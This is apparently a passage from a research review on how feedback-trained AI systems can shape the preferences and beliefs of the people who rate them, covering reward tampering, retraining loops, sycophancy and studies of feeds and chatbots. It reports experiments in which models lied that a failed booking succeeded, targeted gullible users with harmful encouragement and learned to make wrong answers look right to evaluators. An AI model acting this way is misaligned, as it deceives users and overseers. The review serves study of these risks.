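Researchers were concerned about such incentives before the DR-MDP was introduced. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied when a system can achieve its goal more easily by interfering with the process that produces its reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three forms of this interference. A system may rewrite the code of its reward function, manipulate the function's inputs, or influence the users who train a learned reward model. The survey calls the third form feedback tampering.

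The word "tampering" suggests that there was something correct to tamper with. In the survey's notation, the implemented reward function can change over time while the intended one stays fixed, and feedback tampering means moving the implemented function away from the intended one. A DR-MDP has no intended reward function unless the developers choose one, so we can use it to describe what happens to Bob and Diana without claiming that either has been corrupted.

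In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues considered a recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning more about its users. It can also improve by changing which people use it, or what those people are like, so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this change in users auto-induced distributional shift, because the algorithm's own behaviour alters the data it is tested on.

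"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that a change in the training method can reveal it. The same distinction applies to the DR-MDP, where an influence incentive means that the highest-scoring policies for an objective change people. Training may still not find one of those policies. For instance, a system that practises in ten-step episodes cannot practise a strategy that takes fifty steps. If it learns from simulated users whose tastes never change, it cannot discover that changing users' tastes increases its reward.

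In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains against it. The language model's answers can't change the reward model, so at that stage training doesn't reward the language model for changing anyone's mind. But the reward model has learned to predict which answers labellers preferred. If compliments made the labellers rate answers more highly, training will favour compliments, and the resulting chatbot may flatter its users even though nobody's preferences changed during its training.

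People can also change without the system having any incentive to change them. Everitt and colleagues were interested in cases where interfering with its reward helps a system reach its goal. The DR-MDP's definition of an incentive is broader and includes side effects, as long as all the best policies have them. A system can still influence people without meeting this definition, either because it was badly trained or because its developers happened to pick a policy that influences people over an equally good one that doesn't. We have to test a particular system to learn whether it has found a strategy for influencing people.

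### Why retraining may confirm the change

If a system's reward model no longer matches what people want, developers usually collect new feedback and retrain it. This works well when the old model was mistaken. But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers ask him for new ratings. He gives +100 to conspiracy theories and −100 to doing nothing, and an accurate reward model learns these preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining can therefore leave him a conspiracy theorist. Checking the model against more of his ratings would not reveal a problem either, since it correctly describes what he now wants.

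Researchers who study performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict, call such a resting point performatively stable, meaning that the policy is the best one for the conditions it has created. Bob's example has two stable policies. While the system leaves him alone, his ratings favour leaving him alone, and while it shows him conspiracy theories, his ratings favour showing him more. If the developers retrain the system under either policy, they will get the same policy back.

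*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing methods of repeated retraining lead to stable but suboptimal policies, and looks for the optimal one instead. A performatively optimal policy scores highest once we account for how it changes both its surroundings and the reward. That goal is sensible when the reward measures something like profit, but it would make matters worse for Bob. The system earns 10 points a step from Bob if it leaves him alone, but conspiracy theories soon change him into someone from whom it earns 100 a step, so over a long enough period the optimal policy is to influence him.

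Retraining may not converge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the same ideas to repeated rounds of RLHF and finds that the standard conditions for convergence generally fail, because a small change in the reward model can change the policy a lot. Labellers in the next round may then judge very different answers.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out the long-run outcome of this feedback loop when users' preferences drift according to a simple rule. In each round, a model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the developers train the next model on the picks. With two candidates, the user picks according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Her preferences then move part of the way towards the average of what the new model produces.

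We can apply their equations to clips and articles. Suppose 60% of the model's output is clips, and Mara at first has no preference between the two. She sees two items per round, and her preferences move half of the way each time. (The calculation also sets the sharpness of her choices, τ, to 2, and treats clips and articles as having nothing in common.)

| Round | Chance that she picks a clip over an article | Share of clips after retraining |
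|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 62% |
| 4 | 62% | 72% |
| 6 | 71% | 86% |
| 10 | 86% | 99.7% |

If the model had started with 60% articles, the same equations would have produced a feed of almost nothing but articles, and Mara would have come to prefer them. In both cases, her last picks would strongly favor the feed she had. Yet no step of the process rewards the model for changing her, because the developers only copy her choices and she gets used to what she sees.

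Wei and colleagues prove that, when developers train only on users' picks, any item can end up as the only one the model produces, with users' preferences matching it. They also prove that an item with a large enough early advantage will end up this way, provided that no other item has the same features. If the developers add enough data from a fixed outside source in every round, the system instead settles at the same point wherever it starts. In the example, if half of the training data came from a collection with equal numbers of clips and articles, the feed would return to an even split.

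But that split comes from the collection rather than from Mara's original preferences. If the collection had contained more clips, her preferences would have settled at a different point. Whoever chooses the outside data therefore helps to shape her future tastes, and the paper offers developers an algorithm for choosing that data at low cost. The result also depends on the assumption that people's preferences move towards what they see. Someone who got bored and wanted a change would behave differently.

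Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about retraining. In his example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The actual time depends partly on the video's quality, which the platform can't affect, and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If q is the part due to quality and β is the strength of the platform's influence, each round of retraining turns the old prediction f into

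$$f_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \beta f}{1 + \delta}$$

where δ is a penalty on large predictions. As long as β is at least 0 and less than 1 + δ, the predictions settle at q/(1 + δ − β). Suppose a good article has q = 3 and a clip has q = 2. With β = 0.5 and no penalty, the predictions settle at 6 and 4. Both are too high, but they have the right order, whatever the first model predicted. With β = 2 and no penalty they would grow without limit, but a penalty of δ = 2 would bring them to 3 and 2.

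This depends on the platform having the same influence on every item. Hardt also analyses the case where its influence varies, which can change the order. If prominence has no effect on the article but β = 0.5 for the clip, then with no penalty the predictions settle at 3 for the article and 4 for the clip, so the clip ranks higher. A penalty above 0.5 would restore the right order in this example. Developers could also estimate β for each item from how much its prediction changes between successive rounds, as long as its quality and the platform's influence stay constant.

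The crucial assumption in Mara's case is that the system can't influence some part of the signal. If the app only moved clips up her screen, so that she watched more of them but still liked articles better, her underlying taste could serve as the quality q, and careful retraining might recover it. But if a year of clips changed her taste, q has changed along with her ratings. Retraining could then converge on what she likes now without recovering anything about what she liked before.

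## Do models trained on feedback learn to shape the feedback?

A reward for influencing raters matters only if models learn to earn it. In experiments, language models have learned to win approval they didn't deserve, sometimes within a few rounds of training. Mostly they exploited what raters already liked or gave raters false beliefs. In Mara's case, the system changes her and then collects better ratings from her. The closest any experiment has come to this is one set-up with simulated users.

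### Training on users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, Llama talked with simulated users, and another language model rated each conversation as the user would. The researchers then trained Llama on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

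| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful she already wants to do | To encourage her |
| Booking a ticket | Good news, although the booking tool has failed | To lie that it worked, or to talk her out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Advice that led her to try it, because she then has a good experience | To leave out the risks |
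| Politics | Agreement with her views | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In the therapy and politics conversations, users wanted support or agreement from the start. In the booking conversations, the model changed only what users believed. In the advice conversations, by contrast, the model's answer affects what happens to the user before she gives her later ratings. Someone unsure whether to try smoking, for example, might try it, enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful step.

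Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic because everyone who goes ahead has a good experience. They think a real model could learn to pick out the people most likely to have a good experience. They tested for such targeting in the therapy conversations by making only some users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of harmful encouragement. A short background described each gameable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and every other user as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice. It still did so when the backgrounds no longer described the gameable users as gullible.

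A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. Training had little effect on the model's scores in standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The researchers also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing ordinary safety training into every round achieved little, even when it supplied 75% of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could have given its developers false confidence. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to raise doubts about the trip, which is harder to detect.

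When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answers, so it is weak evidence either that the model has a sincere but distorted view of what helps people or that it plans to manipulate them.

The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. All of these models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on the leading models of 2026. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. The theory predicts that longer horizons make influence worse, but training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether they do.

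### What real people reward

Simulated users are a poor guide to how often real people would reward such behaviour. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. On average, the simulated users ranked the chatbots in the same order as the real people. But the simulated users flattered the chatbots far more, and the more they did so, the less the chatbots flattered them in the next message. In the real conversations, flattery from either side predicted slightly more flattery from the other.

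We can therefore learn little about real users from the rates in Williams's experiments. However, the result about targeting depends only on a few people rewarding harmful encouragement, and some very likely do.

Kirk and colleagues tested four chatbots, two of which were versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on ratings that the participants and others had given in 2023. On a 100-point scale, people rated these two about four to six points higher than the version without that training. An AI grader also scored them higher on three traits.

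| Trait, on a ten-point scale | Increase with training | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored answers) | 0.46 | 4.88 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | 0.63 | 1.11 |

The figures in the last column control for the other traits and the length of the answers. Multiplying across each row suggests that greater specificity raised the trained chatbots' ratings by about 2.2 points, sycophancy by about 1.1 and relationship-seeking by about 0.7. These are correlations, but they suggest that training made the answers more useful as well as more flattering. The trained chatbots can't have caused the preference for flattery in the training data, because people gave those ratings two years before encountering these chatbots.

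Training can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out to trace this from biased comparisons, through a biased reward model, to the behaviour of the final model. A standard result about RLHF gives a sense of the size of the effect. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the policy that does best gives each answer y the probability

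$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward model's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people pick a flattering answer over a plain one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.5, and the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers. With λ = 0.25 the trained model would flatter in 65% of its answers, and with λ = 0.1 it would do so in 97%.

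In Meta's live test with heart reactions, one version of the chatbot received 28% more hearts but scored 16% lower for helpfulness, while a more cautious version received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower. Han and colleagues traced part of the gain to goodbyes. People tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. After training, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. It seems to have learned to move conversations toward their end, when people tend to leave hearts.

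Users may also reward conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Users tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them, for instance by distorting their view of reality. The paper warns that training on such ratings could create a harmful incentive.

### Why user tests missed the problem with GPT-4o

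OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how favourable ratings can get a flawed model through testing as well as training. Before the release, OpenAI gave the updated model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on most of the company's other tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

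Two days after finishing the release, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. Restoring the previous version then took about a day.

When the company tested new models on users, it looked at the same kind of ratings it had added to the training reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, both training and tests based on their ratings will favour a flattering model. The expert testers' doubts were useful partly because they came from a different source.

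We can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison without the ratings. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### When raters can't check the answer

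Flattery wins approval by appealing to what people want, but a model can also win approval by convincing them that a wrong answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with the correct answers, before and after RLHF. For questions about long stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right answer from two options. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more for correct verdicts, so they had good reason to look for errors.

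| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending a wrong answer. On the programming problems, its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators wanted correct answers throughout, so the training made their beliefs less accurate without changing their preferences.

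There are serious doubts about how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (Carroll also co-led the experiments with simulated users) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that during training on the story questions, the model saw only the beginning of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer. The reward model never saw the story. Since the model couldn't work out most answers, it could do little to raise its score except sound convincing. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because human evaluators often face the same limits.

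Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment for the general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model but again left out part of the story, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

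They didn't repeat the other two settings or the tests with human evaluators, so people might still find the improved model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before.

Together, the two studies suggest that training favours persuasion over accuracy when neither the model nor its judge can find the right answer. Developers can avoid this in training by supplying the missing information. That is harder when the judges are ordinary users, who often ask a chatbot about something because they can't check it themselves.

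### How firmly do raters hold their preferences?

Raters whose preferences were weak to begin with would be easier for a system to influence. Wu (2026) tested how well annotators keep track of their own choices in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and were sometimes asked to explain their choice on a second page. In 200 cases, that page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They did not object in 91% of those cases.

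One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The second page showed the answer they had not chosen, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The 91% is not an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Wu made the swaps after people had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show a system exploiting anyone. Some participants may have noticed without saying so at the time, since 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in a questionnaire at the end. But people who can readily defend either answer probably don't have a strong preference between them.

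In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on the result. He measured the reward signal as the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved this difference for the small model DeBERTa, while the larger Gemma-2-2B required about 33%.

The damage barely changed how often the reward model agreed with people, which is the usual check. With 10% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa's agreement fell by less than one percentage point. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal in both models, and did much more harm than reversing the 30% with the clearest winners.

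Influence that pushes every rater the same way is more dangerous than random error. Suppose 73 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. If we reverse 24 of the 100 labels at random, A still wins by about 62 to 38. But if a system persuades 24 of A's supporters to switch, B wins by 51 to 49, and collecting more labels under the same influence would not correct the result.

Replacing the annotators with language models wouldn't remove the problem either. When Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected. But when he told them that he thought the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, most gave in, at a median rate of 91.4% across the 13 models for which he ran this test correctly. A system that learned to argue with such a judge could probably win a lot of undeserved approval.

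### Asking for feedback after the consequences

People can often judge advice better once they have seen its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting feedback at that point, or showing raters simulated consequences first. Their main example is a shopping assistant. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution may be delighted when the assistant falsely tells her that one has it, then disappointed when it arrives.

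In simplified notation, they compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[\,U(s;\theta)\,] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\,[\,U(s;\theta)\,]$$

U(s; θ) is how good situation s is for a person with preferences θ. In the first formula, the probability of each situation comes from b, her beliefs after talking to the assistant, so the assistant can raise the value by making her too optimistic. In the second, the probabilities come from W, a separate simulation of the world. If the developers keep the conversation out of that simulation, the assistant gains nothing by misleading her about what she will get.

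The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B with simulated customers, one on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the customer learned something about the outcome. They then tested both versions with 200 people, who rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
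|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A purchase that did not meet the customer's needs counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and a suitable purchase at the lowest available price as 1. People initially liked the two assistants about equally, so immediate ratings alone would not have shown which one was misleading them.

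The method corrects mistaken predictions, but it does not correct for changes in what people want, because θ is the same in both formulas. The experiment also kept people's wants fixed. The researchers told each participant what features to look for, so a participant could not, for example, come to prefer a television without 8K resolution after living with one.

If the advice changes the person, waiting to ask for her feedback can make it less reliable. In the advice conversations that Williams and colleagues designed, a user who tried the harmful activity had a good experience and then rated the chatbot more highly. Asking her later would therefore reward the chatbot for persuading her. The final reward objective had the same problem with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned, should help with flattery that people later regret,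 but not with influence that leaves them pleased.

Developers could simulate the consequences of using a system and ask people for feedback before the system changes their preferences. When Mara installed the reading app, for example, they could have shown her a realistic preview of the coming year and asked her to rate it. She would have known more about the consequences but still judged them by her original preferences. This would work only if the preview was accurate, and it would give no weight to anything she might have learned from the year itself.

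## Do people's preferences change through using such systems?

Mara's year with the app is a made-up example, and many of the training experiments used simulated users, but several teams have tested whether feeds and chatbots change real people. The outcomes they measured range from opinions about the war in Ukraine to sadness at the end of a conversation, and not all of them are preferences.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. One layer can change without the others. If Mara opened the app more often than she used to, she might have formed a new habit without changing her values. Her beliefs, which are not one of the four layers, might also have changed.

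### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts, promoted some posts and hid others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

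About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the study, and the rest had used the algorithmic one. The study therefore included two experiments, one in which people switched the algorithm on and one in which they switched it off.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 1,206 | 3,759 |
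| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (may be chance) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (may be chance) |
| Party loyalty and hostility to the other side | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (may be chance) |

These effects are small. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

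Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on. A full reversal would have appeared in the table as about −0.12, and the estimate of +0.02 is precise enough to rule that out. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election, also switched people to a chronological feed and found no effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that such a result doesn't show that an algorithm has no influence, since its influence may persist after it is switched off.

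The accounts people follow may help explain why. Those who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. As a result, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, although this figure comes from a small group who had installed a browser extension. People who later turned the algorithm off would still see posts from the accounts it had led them to follow.

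This makes the result hard to use as a version of Elster's reversibility test. The farm labourer returns to the same farm, but a user who switches back to the chronological feed doesn't get her old feed back unless she also restores her old list of accounts. Her views might persist because she learned something on the algorithmic feed, or because she still reads the activists she read there.

The asymmetry also comes from comparing two different groups, since nobody in the study switched the algorithm both on and off. Users who had chosen the chronological feed tended to be slightly older and better educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

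A longer experiment could put people on the algorithmic feed for several months and then return them all to the chronological one. The researchers would also restore the original follow lists of a randomly chosen half. If only that half went back to their earlier views, the newly followed accounts had been sustaining the change.

It would still be unclear whether anyone's values had changed. The algorithm showed posts from news organisations 58% less often and posts from political activists 27% more often, so users may only have changed their beliefs about Ukraine or the Trump investigations. The survey also asked people to rank policy issues by importance, which is closer to a preference. Those who switched the algorithm on gave more priority to issues such as crime and immigration, but someone who reads about crime every day may rank it higher because she thinks there is more of it. The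 effects also seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, which would fit an algorithm that strengthened leanings people already had.

### Half an hour of one-sided videos

A much shorter exposure can change what people watch but have little effect on what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they had built to resemble YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). In three of them, participants answered a survey on gun control or the minimum wage and came back a week later to watch up to five videos. After each video, the site offered four more. Some participants got three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side, while others got two from each.

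The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The same was true in the fourth experiment, in which some participants watched increasingly extreme videos and others watched videos that stayed at the same level of extremity.

The change in viewing needn't reflect a change in taste. Someone who picked at random would choose a video from the same side half the time with balanced recommendations and three quarters of the time with slanted ones. A recommender that learned from her clicks without accounting for what it had offered would infer a stronger interest in that side, though only the recommendations had changed.

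Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from longer exposure, or strong effects on a small number of susceptible people. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

These findings are compatible with those from X, where party loyalty and hostility didn't change either. Opinions on current events and policy priorities did change there, but they may be less settled than views on gun control. The X users also had seven weeks and could change whom they followed.

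### Picking up a machine's bias

An assistant that gives people answers may teach them to judge as it does. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, first tested this with a task that has a right answer. Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

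A new group of people then judged 300 sets of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before they had seen any of the network's answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they were working with the network, they chose it in 56.3% of their first answers on average, and in 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had picked up its bias from earlier trials rather than just deferring to it. Another group, who saw answers from human partners, showed no such increase.

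The network exaggerated the original bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct labels with a 3% tilt towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3% tilt. When they retrained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because always giving the more common answer was the best it could do. Raters with weak preferences also give inconsistent answers, so a reward model might similarly exaggerate their slight leanings, although this experiment didn't test a reward model.

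Here, people's perception of faces changed, not what they wanted. Nobody had fewer options than before, so this wasn't adaptation in Elster's sense. It was closer to learning from a bad teacher, and the participants' learning was reasonable because they knew the network had been trained for the task. People who worked with an accurate system became more accurate.

The measurements come from trials in which the network was still giving answers, so they don't show how long the bias would have lasted without it. It might have faded quickly, since the first 50 participants began with a bias of nearly seven percentage points and lost most of it with practice. But there is no correct answer about which clips a person should like, so someone whose taste had drifted in this way would have no errors to notice. Across the series of experiments, which involved 1,401 people, participants were often unaware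 of how much the AI had influenced them.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

A trial of chatbot companionship offers better evidence about what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They varied the warmth by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity or subtracting it. Each of 2,028 UK adults then talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

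The researchers wanted to separate liking, the pleasure people take in something, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

| Measure, on a 100-point scale | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 |
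| How helpful it was, whole month | no clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future, end of month | +6 |

People at first liked the warm versions of the chatbot more than the others, but most of that difference disappeared. Even so, people who used the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in AI companions afterwards. This sadness rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose their daily conversations. If they had reacted like the fox in the fable of the sour grapes, they would have started to care less about the chatbot that week.

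Mara's ratings of clips rose as she got used to them, but this trial suggests that familiarity can raise or lower ratings. People rated the cold versions about 0.2 points more engaging each session and the warm ones less engaging by about the same amount, which would not happen if people simply came to like whatever they had. They may have adapted to a cold chatbot because it was the only one on offer, or they may have discovered that they preferred its manner to what they had expected. Swapping the versions halfway through would have helped distinguish these explanations, because each person would then have used both.

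Users' growing attachment may not have come from learning that the chatbot was good for them. After a month, people with warm versions scored no better than people with cold ones on measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection. Their sense that the chatbot understood them also declined from week to week.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the system more while liking it less. This was more common with the warm versions, which produced about one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones. Among those who also talked about personal matters instead of politics, there was about one extra case for every 11 people. The pattern may be an early sign of dependence, but it is much milder than an addiction.

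In a separate group of 1,506 people who each had a single conversation, talking to a warm version had no detectable effect on interest in AI companions a month later. At the end of each study, participants could spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After the month of conversations, 44% did so, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random, so longer exposure may not explain all of the difference. They also measured people's stated intentions at the end of the month, which don't show whether people later acted on them.

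Much would depend on which signal a developer collects. People would rate a warm chatbot much more highly than a less warm one after a first conversation, but its advantage would be much smaller by the twentieth. Unlike in Bob's case, waiting for later ratings would therefore weaken the incentive. But a developer who counted how often people came back might reward the warm chatbot for the attachment it had created, even as people enjoyed it less. The effects were strongest at a moderate level of warmth, and the very warm version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already a little over halfway from Llama's default manner to that moderate level.

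### Do people rate a system higher after it has influenced them?

An AI that takes a user's side in a quarrel can change her view of it and get a better rating from her in the same conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

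| Effect of the endorsing reply, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect also appeared in the letters people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received endorsement, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

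Most people like hearing that they were right, so they might have rated the reply just as highly if it hadn't changed their opinion. One test would be to give the same flattering reply to people who were already sure they were right. If this group rated it as highly as people whose opinion it had changed, agreement alone could explain the higher ratings.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the experiments had no neutral condition. Some of the gap may have come from critical replies that made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a fair midpoint hard to define. Participants answered the questions right after a single exchange, so the experiments don't show whether anyone still felt in the right a week later.

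In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, but its replies affected their judgement of the dispute about as much. A modest rating therefore doesn't mean that a system's influence was also modest.

Ratings from ordinary use provide a much larger sample. *Who's in Charge?* used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over the preceding year or so. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Conversations with at least a moderate potential to disempower users, whether or not any harm followed, received above-average ratings.

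The classifiers also checked for signs that a user had actually changed. The share of thumbs-up was again above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when she seemed to have acted against her own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had written for her. Much of this difference comes from how the classifiers worked, so it is weak evidence that people reward one kind of influence and punish the other. The classifiers often identified actions against a user's values by her expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me", and someone who regrets following advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Most of the people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so they had no reason to complain.

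These are correlations, and nobody can know how the same users would have rated a different answer. Users' ratings also don't pass straight into training. On 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers, a standard preference model (also called a reward model) did not strongly favour or discourage such answers.

Among the rated conversations, the share with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Users may have grown more comfortable with Claude and begun to trust it with decisions they would once have made themselves, which would be a real change in people. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, making personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers didn't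 follow users from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell whether the same people had changed or different people had started leaving ratings.

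## Could what people would want on ideal reflection serve as the reference?

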